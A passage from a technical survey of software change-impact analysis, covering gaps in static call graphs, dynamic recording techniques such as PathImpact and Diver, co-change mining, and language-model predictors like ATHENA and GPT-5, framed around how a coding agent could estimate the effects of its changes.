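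Reflection lets a program find a class or function by name while it runs. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a Java example in which one line stores the text "Target" in a variable and the next looks up the class with that name. The analysis tool OPAL resolves such a lookup only if the name is written directly in it, so it misses a later call to a function of Target that anyone reading the code can see. Service B's database query causes the same kind of problem because it is assembled from shorter strings.

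Callbacks are functions that a program hands to other code to run later. Frameworks, the large libraries on which developers build their apps, rely heavily on them. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that calls execute() on a background task. Android then runs the task's doInBackground function, followed by its onPostExecute function, though the app's code never calls either. A tool that doesn't analyze Android along with the app needs a special rule for each arrangement like this. Malware can exploit missing rules. A malicious program called Scylla uses Android's job scheduler to start its harmful code, and only 4 of the 13 tools in the study could trace a path to the point where it starts.

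Researchers call a call graph sound if it includes every call that some run of the program could make. Proofs of soundness apply to a model of the language, and real tools leave features out of that model, so a claim that an analysis is sound means little without a list of the features it covers. Zhong and colleagues show such an omission with a short Java program that contains a lambda, a small unnamed function often used as a callback. With default settings, class hierarchy analysis in the Java framework Soot misses the call inside the lambda because Soot treats the instruction that creates the lambda as a call to an unknown function. Rapid type analysis in another framework, WALA, finds the call, although in theory class hierarchy analysis should find every real call that rapid type analysis finds.

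The omissions are often deliberate. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) summarizes an argument by Livshits and colleagues that practical whole-program analyses are unsound by design and that researchers should measure the consequences. Samhi and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of the Android tools. The five who replied were not surprised and said they had not set out to build a complete call graph.

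Even a complete call graph would leave out some dependencies. Li and colleagues mention code that writes a file and other code that reads it. If a programmer changes the file's format, the code that reads it may fail, although no call or variable connects the two pieces of code.

### How many calls the tools find

To measure recall, researchers usually run a program, record its calls, and check what share of them appear in the static graph. The Android, JavaScript and 2023 Python figures below come from Samhi and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, respectively. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski report the other two, one from a study by Sui and colleagues and one from the DyPyBench benchmark.

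| Language and date | Tool | Programs | Ground truth | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, 2020 | Doop | 31 programs | Recorded runs | 88% (median) |
| Android, 2024 | 13 tools | 126 apps | Methods that ran during five minutes of random input | 39% of methods (average) |
| JavaScript, 2022 | WALA, pessimistic version | 10 small web apps | Scripted runs | 37% of calls |
| JavaScript, 2022 | WALA, optimistic version | The same 10 apps | Scripted runs | 76% of calls |
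| Python, 2023 | PyCG | 6 applications | Test runs and manual inspection | 76% of calls |
| Python, 2023 | JARVIS | The same 6 applications | Test runs and manual inspection | 82% of calls |
| Python, 2024 | PyCG | 39 projects | Recorded runs | 49% of calls |

The table can't be used to rank the tools or the languages because the studies differ too much. PyCG, for example, scores 76 percent in one study and 49 percent in another. Most of the calls it missed in DyPyBench were to functions of Python's built-in types, such as the call to totals.get on line 15. These misses may matter little for impact analysis, since an agent working on program C won't change how Python's dictionaries work. Misses in chains of calls into libraries matter more, and when Huang and colleagues scored those chains, recall fell to 48 percent for PyCG and 60 percent for JARVIS.

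WALA's optimistic version follows functions that a JavaScript program passes to, or returns from, other functions. The pessimistic version does not, which explains 74 percent of the calls it missed. Dynamic property access accounted for 70 percent of the optimistic version's misses. The programs followed no single pattern in computing the property names, so no simple fix would recover most of these calls. Some other gaps were easy to close. Giving WALA basic descriptions of built-in functions raised recall by up to five percentage points. But high recall can come with low precision. On an app that uses the React framework, the optimistic version found most of the real calls, but fewer than 5 percent of the edges in its graph were correct.

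On Android apps, the tools missed an average of 61 percent of the methods that ran, and the more precise algorithms missed more. FlowDroid, a tool that looks for data leaks, missed 1,294 methods per app with class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with its most precise algorithm. Greater precision should remove only false edges from the call graph, and the researchers could not determine whether the algorithms or their implementations caused the additional misses.

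The tools' failures often began at entry points, the methods that Android or another framework starts without any call from the app's code. The tools missed about a third of these. The missed entry points made up only 20 percent of all the missed methods, but the rest were further along chains of calls that began at entry points. Tools designed to fill gaps in FlowDroid's graph helped little. A published list of Android callbacks would also help little, because it matched only 379 of the roughly 1.08 million methods that ran in the full set of 1,000 apps.

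### What recorded runs leave out

Even these figures are probably too high, because a recording contains only the calls that a program made on particular inputs. Further runs may reveal more missed calls but can't remove those already found, so the number of missed calls is always a minimum.

The percentage is less certain, because the program may be able to make calls that nobody has recorded. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 recorded calls, for a measured recall of 80 percent, and the program could make another 50. If the tool finds 30 of those 50, its true recall is 110/150, or 73 percent. If it finds 45, its true recall is 125/150, or 83 percent.

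There are reasons to expect the lower result. Samhi and colleagues did not record which functions reflective calls ran, so their recordings have some of the same gaps as the static graphs. Their random input reached only 8 percent of the methods in an average app. They compared the tools on the 126 of 1,000 apps that every tool could analyze, which were probably among the simplest. Huang and colleagues removed calls that the Python interpreter makes on its own. It therefore seems best to treat recall against recorded runs as an upper estimate of true recall.

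Call graphs drawn by hand can also miss calls. PyCG's developers drew them for five Python projects, spending about ten hours on each. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran two of those projects and recorded the direct calls. In asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions, 34 of the 145 direct calls they observed were missing from the manual graph, though PyCG's developers may not have meant to count all of these as calls. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 21 of 87 were missing, and all 21 were ordinary calls.

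### Small gaps with large effects

Recall counts every edge equally, but some edges matter far more than others. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also built graphs of the two programs with Joern, a code analysis tool, and followed the calls from each program's starting points. In asciinema, these calls led to only 11 of 134 functions. When they ran the program, 113 of the other 123 functions ran too.

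Asciinema stores a class for each command, such as "play" or "record", and looks it up when the user types the command. Joern's graph had no edge for that lookup, so everything beyond it appeared unreachable. Adding four missing edges would have connected 50 of the 113 functions. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran, and one missing edge had cut off 11 of them. The researchers chose these programs because Joern's graphs disagreed with the manual ones, so error rates this high are probably not typical.

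The same gaps would cause an impact analysis, which follows the chains in the other direction, to miss effects. If an agent broke the function that records the terminal, the "record" command would stop working, but Joern's graph has no path from that function back to the start of the program.

### Why edges go missing

Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz to explain individual missing edges. It runs Java programs and compares the calls they make with the static call graphs from WALA, OPAL and Soot. For a missed call, an AI agent proposes which pattern in the program caused the problem and which part of the static analysis tool's code fails to handle it. CGRizz then checks that the pattern occurs when the program runs, writes a small program that reproduces the miss, and adds a warning at the suspected place in the tool's code to see whether it goes off. It accepts the explanation only if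 all three results support it.

The researchers examined 1,459 missed edges. The agent explained 151 of them directly, and a manual audit confirmed every explanation. CGRizz matched another 1,227 to explanations it already had. These matches were less reliable. When CGRizz reanalyzed 100 of them from scratch, it found the same cause for 86.

The causes included reflection with a name held in a variable, objects that Java generates while a program runs, and errors that Java raises without an explicit instruction. Others were more ordinary. In one case, WALA failed to track an object because the program had stored it in a standard collection and retrieved it later. The three largest groups of causes accounted for almost half of the matched edges.

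A standard suite of small programs, each written to test one difficult language feature, contained the causes of only 2.9 percent of the missed edges in real programs. The causes in real programs usually involved interactions between an application, its libraries and its frameworks. Soot's developers corrected three of the five problems reported to them. WALA's developers called one of theirs an intentional trade-off, and agreed that their documentation should explain it better.

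For an agent, the warnings may be more useful than the explanations. An ordinary tool returns an empty list both when a change affects nothing and when the tool has missed the code that uses the changed part. A tool with CGRizz's warnings shows where its analysis is incomplete, so the agent could run more tests or ask a person. On eight new programs, the warnings covered 5 of 6 causes of missed calls for WALA, 9 of 12 for Soot and 9 of 11 for OPAL. The paper does not report how many warnings were false alarms, because a warning may be correct even if no recorded run shows a missed call.

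Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a simpler approach, which did less well. It changed "unreachable" to "unknown" for functions with certain suspicious features, such as a name that begins with an underscore. This caught 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned possible security problems, because it checked only the function and its file, and the missing edges could be several calls away.

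An agent can also rewrite code so that static tools can follow it. Guided by CGRizz's explanations, a coding agent removed the cause of 30 of 47 missed edges, and the programs still passed their tests. The remaining 17 edges involved functions that the agent could not safely replace, or behavior that no tool could determine without running the program. In one program, replacing a single reflective step with an ordinary one recovered 31 missed calls.

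## Dynamic analysis of recorded executions

Dynamic analysis runs a program and records the calls it makes, whereas a static tool has to infer the possible calls. The recording shows which function the program called, even if the program looked it up by a name assembled while running. But the prediction depends on which inputs someone ran.

### Marking what runs after a change

PathImpact, which Law and Rothermel introduced in 2003, uses the order in which methods run, because a change can't affect a method whose last run ends before the changed code first runs. The tool adds code to the program that logs each method's starts and returns. An engineer runs the program, usually on its test suite, and then selects a method they plan to change. PathImpact finds where that method starts in the log. It marks as possibly affected the method itself, every method that starts later, and every method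 that the program returns into later. It includes this last group because a method waiting on a call can use the call's result or data that the call altered.

Cai and Santelices illustrate this with a program of six methods. Here it is in Python instead of Java. The program starts with M0.

```
 1  t = 0
 2  def M1(f, z):
 3      M2(f + z)
 4      return M3(f, 1)
 5  def M2(m):
 6      if m > 0:
 7          M5()
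 8  def M3(a, b):
 9      return b * b - a
10  def M4():
11      global t
12      t = 10
13  def M5():
14      return t > 10
15  def M0():
16      if M1(4, -3) > 0:
17          M4()
```

M0 calls M1 with the numbers 4 and −3, and M1 passes their sum, 1, to M2. Because 1 is greater than 0, M2 calls M5. M1 then calls M3, which returns 1 × 1 − 4 = −3. M0 calls M4 only if that result is positive, so M4 never runs.

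| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | M0 starts |
| 1 | M1 starts |
| 2 | M2 starts |
| 3 | M5 starts |
| 4 | M5 returns into M2 |
| 5 | M2 returns into M1 |
| 6 | M3 starts |
| 7 | M3 returns into M1 |
| 8 | M1 returns into M0 |

Suppose an agent plans to change M2, which starts at time 2. M5 and M3 start after that, and the program later returns into M2, M1 and M0. The estimated impact set is therefore M0, M1, M2, M3 and M5, which is every method that ran. If the engineer records several runs, PathImpact combines their impact sets.

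### First and last times

A log of every call can become very long. In 2005, Apiwattanapong, Orso and Harrold showed that recording two numbers per method produces the same result as the full log. Their technique, called execute-after sequences, keeps only the times of each method's first and last events, where an event is the method starting or control returning to it.

| Method | First event | Last event |
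|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0 | 8 |
| M1 | 1 | 7 |
| M2 | 2 | 4 |
| M3 | 6 | 6 |
| M4 | none | none |
| M5 | 3 | 3 |

The impact set contains every method whose last event is no earlier than the first event of the changed method. M2's first event is at time 2, and all five methods that ran have a later last event, so its impact set contains all five. M3's first event is at time 6, after M2 and M5 had finished, so its impact set is M0, M1 and M3.

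Recording only first and last times can take much less storage than keeping full logs. Cai's *Hybrid Program Dependence Approximation for Effective Dynamic Impact Prediction* reports that for OpenNLP, a language-processing toolkit, full logs took 83.9 megabytes, while first and last times took 0.3 megabytes.

The times are correct only if the tool records every return. If M3 stopped with an error that no method handled, the original technique would not record the returns into M1 and M0, so it would leave both out of M3's impact set. Cai and Santelices fixed this by wrapping each method in code that records the return and then passes the error on.

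Cai and Santelices chose PathImpact with execute-after sequences for their accuracy study because it offered the best known balance of precision and overhead. CoverageImpact has lower overhead, but it ignores the order in which methods run and is much less precise. InfluenceDynamic also tracks the values that methods pass to each other. Cai and Santelices report in *A Framework for Cost-Effective Dependence-Based Dynamic Impact Analysis* that tracking these values made it only 3 to 4 percent more precise, with about ten times the overhead.

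### Comparing two executions

The tool predicts the same five methods for any change to M2. To find the methods that a change really affects, Cai and Santelices compare runs of the old and new versions, a technique called execution differencing. This is the comparison when the agent reverses the test in line 6, from "m > 0" to "m < 0":

| Line | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
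| 3 | passes 1 | passes 1 |
| 6 | true | false |
| 7 | runs | does not run |
| 14 | false | does not run |
| 9 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 |
| 16 | false | false |

Only lines 6, 7 and 14 differ, and they belong to M2 and M5, so the prediction has a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1. M0, M1 and M3 run or resume after M2 starts, but they use nothing that M2 produces.

This comparison works only if the change is the sole difference between the two runs. Four of the programs that Cai and Santelices studied used the system clock or random numbers, so the researchers made both versions receive the same sequence of times and numbers. They note that this is almost impossible for many programs. The method also needs a lot of memory. Three of the 32 tests for PDFBox, which processes PDF documents, ran out of memory on a machine with 80 gigabytes. The researchers also traced the effects of a small sample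 of changes to two of the programs by hand, and every time they found the same affected methods as execution differencing.

### Thousands of artificial changes

Cai and Santelices needed far more changes to estimate average accuracy than they could write by hand, so they used their tool SENSA. It uses sensitivity analysis, which measures how much one part of a system influences the others. SENSA replaces the value that a line computes with a random value of the same type and reruns the program.

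SENSA, originally built to predict impact, reruns the program with many different random values and counts how often each statement behaves differently. This gives a frequency for each statement instead of a yes or no, which is closer to the graded estimate that an impact penalty needs. But each prediction takes many runs, and the random values may not resemble the change an agent is considering.

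SENSA supplied the changes for the accuracy study. The randomly altered program served as the old version and the original as the new one, so each change resembled a bug fix. The researchers made 7,560 such changes, one at a time, in eight Java programs ranging from a 290-line scheduler to ArgoUML, a diagram editor with 102,400 lines. The researchers also changed between two and ten methods at once.

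Two further sets of changes came from people. Other researchers had planted faults in four of the programs for their own experiments, and Cai and Santelices used the fixes for 28 of those faults. They also took 113 changes from the public histories of PDFBox, the build tool Ant, and an encryption library called XML-security. Developers had made these changes in the course of their work, and each change altered about 13 methods on average.

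| Kind of change | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one method | 48% | 55% | 34% |
| Random, ten methods | 50% | 56% | 39% |
| Fixes of planted faults | 47% | 87% | 51% |
| Developers' changes | 38% | 50% | 34% |

For an average developer's change, the tool listed 338 methods, of which about 207 were unaffected, and it missed 147 affected methods. *Estimating the Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis using Sensitivity Analysis*, an earlier study by Cai, Santelices and Xu, used only random changes and planted faults. It reported precision of 47 to 52 percent and recall of 56 to 87 percent, so including developers' changes made the technique look less accurate.

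The average F1 scores are lower than one might expect from the average precision and recall, because many predictions did well on one measure and badly on the other. For random changes to one method, the average F1 was 34 percent, whereas a single prediction with the average precision of 48 percent and recall of 55 percent would have an F1 of 51 percent. Someone using the tool would not know which measure a given prediction did well on.

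The recall figures overstate the share of effects the tool finds, because they count only effects that appeared in the tests used for the predictions. Recording more tests would reveal more of the program's behavior but would not recover the effects the tool missed on the original tests.

### Code that runs later but is unrelated

Precision is low because a method can run after another without depending on it. When the researchers changed one number deep inside the scheduler, 18 of its 24 methods ran afterward, but only 8 of them used the number, directly or indirectly. Precision for random changes was lowest, at 29 percent, in BCEL, a library for analyzing compiled Java programs. On average, the tool predicted that 258 methods would be affected, and 88 actually were. It did better on PDFBox, perhaps because PDFBox processes a document in stages that feed into each other.

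### Code that the change activates

Low recall is more surprising. It occurs because a change can make the program do something that it did not do in the recording. PathImpact should not miss anything that M2 affected in the recorded run itself, since all of that must have happened after M2 started.

Suppose the agent changes line 9 from "b * b - a" to "a * a - b". M3 now returns 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 instead of −3, so the test in line 16 succeeds and M4 runs for the first time. The tool predicted M0, M1 and M3. The change affects those three and M4, so precision is 1 and recall is 3/4. A static tool could have found M4, because line 16 uses M3's result to decide whether M4 runs.

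Dynamic analysis misses more of the affected methods when the recorded run ends early. In 1,765 of the random changes, the old version logged at most half as many events as the new one, often because it crashed. For these changes, precision was 78 percent and recall was 38 percent, compared with 39 percent and 60 percent for the other random changes. A short recording contains mostly code that runs soon after the changed line. That code is more likely to be related to the change, but the recording leaves out everything that would have run later. In Ant, the tool predicted an average of 50 affected methods for such changes, while the actual average was 422. An agent fixing a crash would have the same difficulty if its only recording came from the program that crashed.

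A recording of normal length can be just as misleading. The researchers examined five changes to XML-security for which recall was almost zero. The program logged about as many events after each change as before it, but it mostly ran different code from the changed line onward. None of the developers' changes shortened a run substantially either, yet the tool missed half of their effects on average.

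### Planted faults and real changes

Recall in everyday work is probably lower than the 87 percent measured for planted faults. Most of these faults let the program keep running, so the recording already contained much of the code that the fix would affect. The measurement also covered only 28 planted faults.

It is less clear why developers' changes scored worse than random ones. Part of the difference may come from the choice of programs, since the random changes covered eight and the developers' changes only three. The next table compares both kinds of change on the same three programs and leaves out random changes whose recorded run was unusually short.

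| Program | Random changes: precision, recall | Developers' changes: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 65%, 59% | 24%, 56% |
| XML-security | 56%, 38% | 60%, 57% |
| PDFBox | 46%, 55% | 38%, 38% |

The tool had lower precision and recall for developers' changes than for random changes in Ant and PDFBox, but higher precision and recall in XML-security. The largest gap was in precision for Ant, where the tool listed an average of 432 methods per developer's change, 323 of them false alarms. The number of methods changed is probably not the main cause, because random changes to ten methods had about the same precision as random changes to one. Overall recall for developers' changes was 50 percent, but with 113 changes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent, which includes the recall for random changes. The evidence for lower precision is stronger, at least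 for these three programs.

### Removing false alarms with static dependences

Cai later developed Diver, which combines a recording with a static dependency graph. The graph includes data and control dependences as well as calls. Diver reads the full recording forward from the changed method and tracks where an effect could have spread. It adds a later method to the impact set only if a dependence connects that method to code the effect has already reached.

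The kind of dependence determines how far an effect can travel. An effect passed through an argument or a returned value can reach only the next method in the log. An effect passed through shared memory can reach any later method that reads the data, and a control dependence can also link methods far apart in the log.

In the six-method program, these rules produce the correct impact set for the reversed comparison in M2. They keep M5 because line 6 determines whether it runs, and they remove M0, M1 and M3 because M2 returns nothing and writes no shared data. But Diver would still miss M4 when the agent changes M3, because it analyzes only methods that appear in the log, although its graph shows that M4 depends on the test in line 16.

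Cai ran Diver on ten Java programs and computed the impact set of every method that the tests had reached. Compared with execute-after sequences, Diver reduced the average set from 278 methods to 105 and the median from 151 to 11. On average, each Diver set was 35 percent of the size of its counterpart. The figure was 17 percent for BCEL but 67 percent for JABA, whose parts depend heavily on each other. For 183 sets of methods that developers had changed together, Diver's impact sets were on average 50 percent of the size of those from execute-after sequences.

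Cai describes these results as increases in precision of 100 to 186 percent. If a list shrinks to 35 percent of its length and loses only false alarms, its precision rises by a factor of about 2.9. A typical prediction in the accuracy study can't improve that much, because precision for random changes averaged 48 percent there, and multiplying that by 2.9 gives well over 100 percent. The lists are much shorter, but their lengths don't show how precisely they predict the effects of real changes.

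Diver also takes more time and storage. These are the averages for the ten programs:

| Cost | Execute-after sequences | Diver |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the program, once per version | 1 minute | 27 minutes |
| Running the tests (17 seconds without recording) | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Finding one impact set | 0.1 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Storing the recorded data | 0.4 MB | 25 MB |

Diver found half of its impact sets in less than two seconds each. The preparation is a bigger obstacle, since it took about two hours for ArgoUML. Cai suggests doing it overnight, which may suit a human team, but a coding agent can produce a new version of the program every few minutes. The agent would have to wait for a new graph or use one that no longer matched the code.

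DiverOnline, a variant of Diver, finds impact sets while the program runs, so it doesn't have to store a log. It finds the same sets as Diver and, on average, takes half as long to find them for every method at once.

### Adding more runtime data

In *DIAPRO*, Cai, Santelices and Thain added two more kinds of recorded data. The first is statement coverage, a record of which lines ran. If an effect could reach a method only through a line that never ran, the tool removes that method from its results. The second is a record of which objects in memory each variable referred to. Static analysis may conclude that two variables could refer to the same object, and so assume that a change made through one is visible through the other. If the two never referred to the same object in the recording, the tool drops the dependence.

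Statement coverage reduced the average impact set from 35 to 32 percent of the original set's size. Using both kinds of data in full detail reduced it to 29 percent but raised the average time per query from 55 to 69 seconds. An earlier version of the framework gave similar results on seven programs. Static dependences alone reduced the sets to 38 percent, and adding the extra data reduced them only to 34 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the static graph.

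Coverage data could also lead the tool to remove real effects from its predictions. Suppose a billing program writes to a list of overdue accounts only if a balance is negative, and no test produces a negative balance. The tool would then remove every method that reads the list. If the agent's change makes some balances negative, the program will start writing to the list, and those methods will behave differently.

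### Recall that the researchers assumed

The papers on Diver and DIAPRO measure how much shorter the impact sets become, assuming that the shorter sets omit nothing important. Cai checked this assumption for Diver. For every method the tests reached, he computed a forward slice limited to the dependences that the recorded run exercised. He also identified the affected methods by hand for a random sample of up to 20 methods per program. Diver's sets contained everything that either check found.

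However, both checks used the unchanged program. They show that Diver finds the methods that depended on the chosen method during the recorded run, but not that it finds the methods an actual change would affect, which is what the 2015 study measured. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in the DIAPRO paper that recall for concrete changes is "very likely to be imperfect".

Diver and DIAPRO can't have better recall than execute-after sequences on the same recordings, because they only remove methods from the impact sets that execute-after sequences produce. On the developers' changes in the accuracy study, their average recall could be at most 50 percent. It might be lower if they also removed some methods that execute-after sequences had correctly included.

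The researchers worked on precision first, partly because people may not bother to read a very long list of effects, even if it is complete. This is reasonable for a tool that helps developers. Completeness matters more for an impact penalty, because software can easily process a long list but can't penalize an agent for an effect that isn't on it. False alarms would still inflate the penalty.

### What a recording can tell an agent

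These techniques make no predictions about code that the recording never reached. The tests for Cai's ten programs reached 83 percent of the methods in the scheduler but 12 percent in ArgoUML and 11 percent in PDFBox. The researchers left the methods that the tests missed out of their averages. In the 2015 study, about two thirds of the developers' revisions changed only comments, declarations or methods that no test reached, so Cai and Santelices couldn't analyze them.

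Suppose the only recorded run of the nightly report program used an empty sales table. The loop would have had nothing to process, so clean_region would never have run, and an agent that checked the effects of changing it would get an empty list. The agent could then use the static graph, or write a test that includes a few sales and record the program again.

Recordings from live use would cover more situations than most test suites do, but they would still leave out rare ones. For example, a recording made one afternoon in March would not include a report that runs at night, and it might not include the code that closes the accounts in December.

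An agent that has already drafted its change can also run the old and new versions on a copy of the system and use execution differencing. In the example, this would reveal M4, because M4 runs in the new version. The method compares what happens with the change to what happens without it, as an impact penalty requires. However, it covers only the inputs that the agent tries, and it works only for changes that the agent can run somewhere without doing harm.

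## Predictions from change history and language models

Static and dynamic analysis look for effects inside the program. A project's history adds another kind of evidence: which files developers have edited together. Language models can also use the names and wording in the code, much as a programmer might guess that two functions called "checkStatusCode" need the same fix.

### Co-change mining

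Co-change mining assumes that if developers often edited two files in the same commit (a set of edits saved together), a change to one file predicts a change to the other. The invented commit log below is for the company whose agent plans to rename a column. The file customer_table.py describes the table.

| Commit | Files edited |
|---|---|
| 1 | customer_table.py, service_a.py, service_b.py |
| 2 | customer_table.py, service_b.py |
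| 3 | service_a.py |
| 4 | customer_table.py, service_b.py, data_guide.md |
| 5 | customer_table.py, service_a.py |
| 6 | service_b.py |

The support of the rule "if customer_table.py changes, service_b.py changes too" is the number of commits that contain both files. Its confidence is the support divided by the number of commits that contain customer_table.py.

support = 3 (commits 1, 2 and 4)

confidence = 3 / 4 = 0.75 (the table's file is also in commit 5)

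The same rule for service_a.py has a support of 2 and a confidence of 2/4. Reversing a rule can change its confidence. A change to data_guide.md predicts a change to the table with a confidence of 1, but only because a single commit contains the guide. Tools therefore usually set a minimum for both support and confidence.

With a minimum support of 2 and a minimum confidence of 0.5, the tool predicts that the rename will affect A and B. It finds B, which the static tool missed, because developers have repeatedly edited B along with the table. It leaves out D, which nobody has edited along with the table. But it still misses C, whose history is in another repository.

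*Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005) describes ROSE, a tool that mines these rules for functions and variables as well as files. In Eclipse, a programming environment, developers had changed a list of user preferences in 11 commits. Ten of those commits also changed the method that sets the default values and a separate properties file, so the rule had a confidence of 0.91. ROSE also linked a C function to a Python function. Finding that link without the change history would require an analysis that covers both languages. It also linked pages of a database manual that contained copies of the same examples, although no path through the code connects them.

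The researchers tested ROSE on eight open-source projects. They gave it one edit from a commit, and it used the earlier history to predict the commit's other edits, with at most ten suggestions. With low thresholds, ROSE made suggestions in 66 percent of cases. In those cases, its average precision was 29 percent and its average recall was 33 percent. At least one of its top three suggestions was correct 70 percent of the time.

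Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether ROSE could catch a forgotten edit. They removed one edit from a commit and raised the thresholds to a support of 3 and a confidence of 0.9. ROSE gave a warning in only 3 percent of these cases, and it gave a false alarm on 2 percent of complete commits. They conclude that programmers should take the warnings seriously, but the warnings' reliability depends on how often programmers forget an edit. If 100 of 1,000 commits were incomplete, ROSE would give about 3 warnings for those and about 18 for the other 900. Some of the 18 might point to edits that the developers had in fact forgotten, but an agent still could not treat a warning as strong evidence of a missing edit, or the absence of a warning as a sign that its change was complete.

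New code has no history, which ROSE partly works around by using the history of the file that contains the new function. For commits that added or deleted code, this raised recall from 19 to 25 percent. Recall was 44 percent for commits that only altered existing code. Rare actions are harder to handle. A company might add columns every month but replace its payment system once in ten years. The log would contain at most one example of the replacement, which isn't enough to tell a real link from a coincidence.

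### Adding text and recorded runs

In *Integrated Impact Analysis for Managing Software Changes* (2012), Gethers, Dit and colleagues combined co-change mining with two other sources of evidence. They first ranked a program's methods by how closely their text matched a bug report or feature request, as in the earlier ArgoUML example. Next, someone followed the steps in the request while a tool recorded which methods ran, and the researchers removed the rest from the ranking. Finally, they took one method that a developer had confirmed needed changing and listed the methods that had changed with it before. The combined prediction takes methods alternately from the filtered ranking and the change-history list.

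For the ArgoUML bug, text alone put the first four relevant methods between 2nd and 37th place. Removing the methods that did not run put relevant methods in 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th place. The history did about as well on its own, with relevant methods in 1st, 4th, 5th and 7th place.

The full test covered 277 change requests in four Java programs with 4,604 to 11,000 methods each. The correct answers were the methods that developers had edited, typically about five per request. The researchers scored lists of 5 to 40 methods.

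| Program | Precision of top 5: text alone | Precision of top 5: all three | Recall of top 40: text alone | Recall of top 40: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgoUML | 7% | 17% | 18% | 41% |
| jEdit | 10% | 18% | 30% | 75% |
| JabRef | 9% | 14% | 28% | 48% |
| muCommander | 7% | 12% | 24% | 46% |

On ArgoUML, the combined method of Gethers and colleagues reached 17 percent precision and 41 percent recall, which were 10 and 23 percentage points higher than with text alone. The paper reports the scores themselves as gains of up to 17 and 41 percent. The largest gain in recall was 45 points, on jEdit.

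These are real improvements, although the combined method also had the advantage of starting from one correct answer. The lists would still take a lot of checking, because on average 37 or 38 of the methods in a list of 40 were false alarms. Even a perfect list of 40 would contain 35 false alarms, since there were only five methods to find, but that doesn't explain the low precision of the top five, which could all have been correct.

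### ATHENA

Matching words works poorly when related methods use different words. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (Yan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) introduced ATHENA, which uses a language model trained on code to compare what methods do. The model, GraphCodeBERT, turns each method into a list of 768 numbers, and methods with similar purposes should get similar lists. The researchers had too few impact analysis examples to train it on, so they trained it to match Java methods with the comments that describe them.

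ATHENA then builds a dependency graph that links methods if one calls the other or both belong to the same class. It adjusts each method's numbers by adding a share of those of its neighbors up to two links away. Finally, it ranks all the other methods by their similarity to the one a developer plans to change.

In one case, a developer changed a method that checks web addresses and also had to change unicodeToASCII, a helper method in another class. Word matching ranked the helper 589th, and the language model alone ranked it 137th. ATHENA ranked it 36th because the method that calls the helper does a similar job to the method that checks web addresses.

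Yan and colleagues also built a dataset called ALEXANDRIA from 910 bug-fixing commits in 25 Java projects. Annotators in an earlier project had labeled every changed line in these commits, which let the researchers leave out edits unrelated to the fix. Because the commits do not show which method the developer changed first, the researchers used each edited method in turn as the starting point and treated the others as the correct answers. This produced 4,405 tasks, with an average of 15 correct answers among 3,346 methods.

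Because ATHENA returns a ranking, the researchers used ranking scores. Suppose a task has two correct answers, which a tool ranks 2nd and 5th.

reciprocal rank = 1/2 = 0.50

average precision = (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45

The reciprocal rank depends only on the rank of the first correct answer. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each correct answer. The table gives both scores averaged over all tasks, and the share of tasks with a correct answer in the top ten.

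| Technique | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean average precision | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 50.0% | 25.6% | 69.8% |
| Language model without the graph | 52.4% | 28.9% | 73.9% |
| ATHENA | 60.3% | 35.2% | 81.5% |
| ATHENA, other classes only | 45.1% | 23.4% | 61.6% |

Much of ATHENA's advantage comes from developers' habit of editing several methods of one class together. Moving methods from the same class up the ranking, without using the graph, gave a mean reciprocal rank of 60.7 percent and a mean average precision of 37.2 percent, slightly better than ATHENA. An agent that already has the class open gains little from seeing its other methods ranked higher. The graph was more useful for finding methods in other classes, where it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 40.4 to 45.1 percent.

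### Asking GPT-5

In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (December 2025), Stengg, Macho and Pinzger tested whether a general-purpose language model could make these predictions. They took 40 commits from ALEXANDRIA's projects, and two of the researchers decided by hand which edits had triggered the others. This gave 192 pairs of related edits. In one pair, a developer changed a counter from a plain integer to an object, so the code that sets up the class also had to create that object.

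GPT-5 received the names of the triggering edits and a link to the code as it was before the commit, and had to name everything in the Java code that "must be modified" as a result. In a second test, it also received the diff, which shows the lines that the triggering edits added and removed. An answer counted only if its full name matched exactly.

| Model | Median F1, without and with the diff | Upper-quartile F1 without the diff | Upper-quartile F1 with the diff |
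|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 and 0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

A median of 0 means that GPT-5 named no correct items in more than half of the commits. The upper quartile is the score that the best quarter of commits reached or exceeded. Its increase suggests that the diff helped. A coding agent would usually have a diff.

The setup probably held the model back. Whole projects did not fit in the prompt, so GPT-5 had to read the code on GitHub through web search. In two cases it looked at the wrong version. In the second test, GPT-5-mini opened no folders from the right version for 22 of the 40 commits. A coding agent with a local copy of the code could list every use of a name in seconds.

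Exact matching was also strict and gave no credit for naming the right method with one wrong parameter type. The researchers ran each test only once, and OpenAI has since released newer models. These results are therefore weak evidence about what current agents can do. However, GPT-5 may have seen these public projects, including the later edits, during training, which could have raised its scores.

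### Giving the model a list to start from

Later studies gave language models more help. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents RIPPLE, a tool that first collects candidate methods from the change history and the dependency graph. This step removes 86 percent of a project's methods on average and keeps 77 percent of the correct methods. A language model then reads the bug report, writes a plan for the change, and uses the plan to choose among the candidates. The model chooses several times, and RIPPLE keeps only the methods chosen every time.

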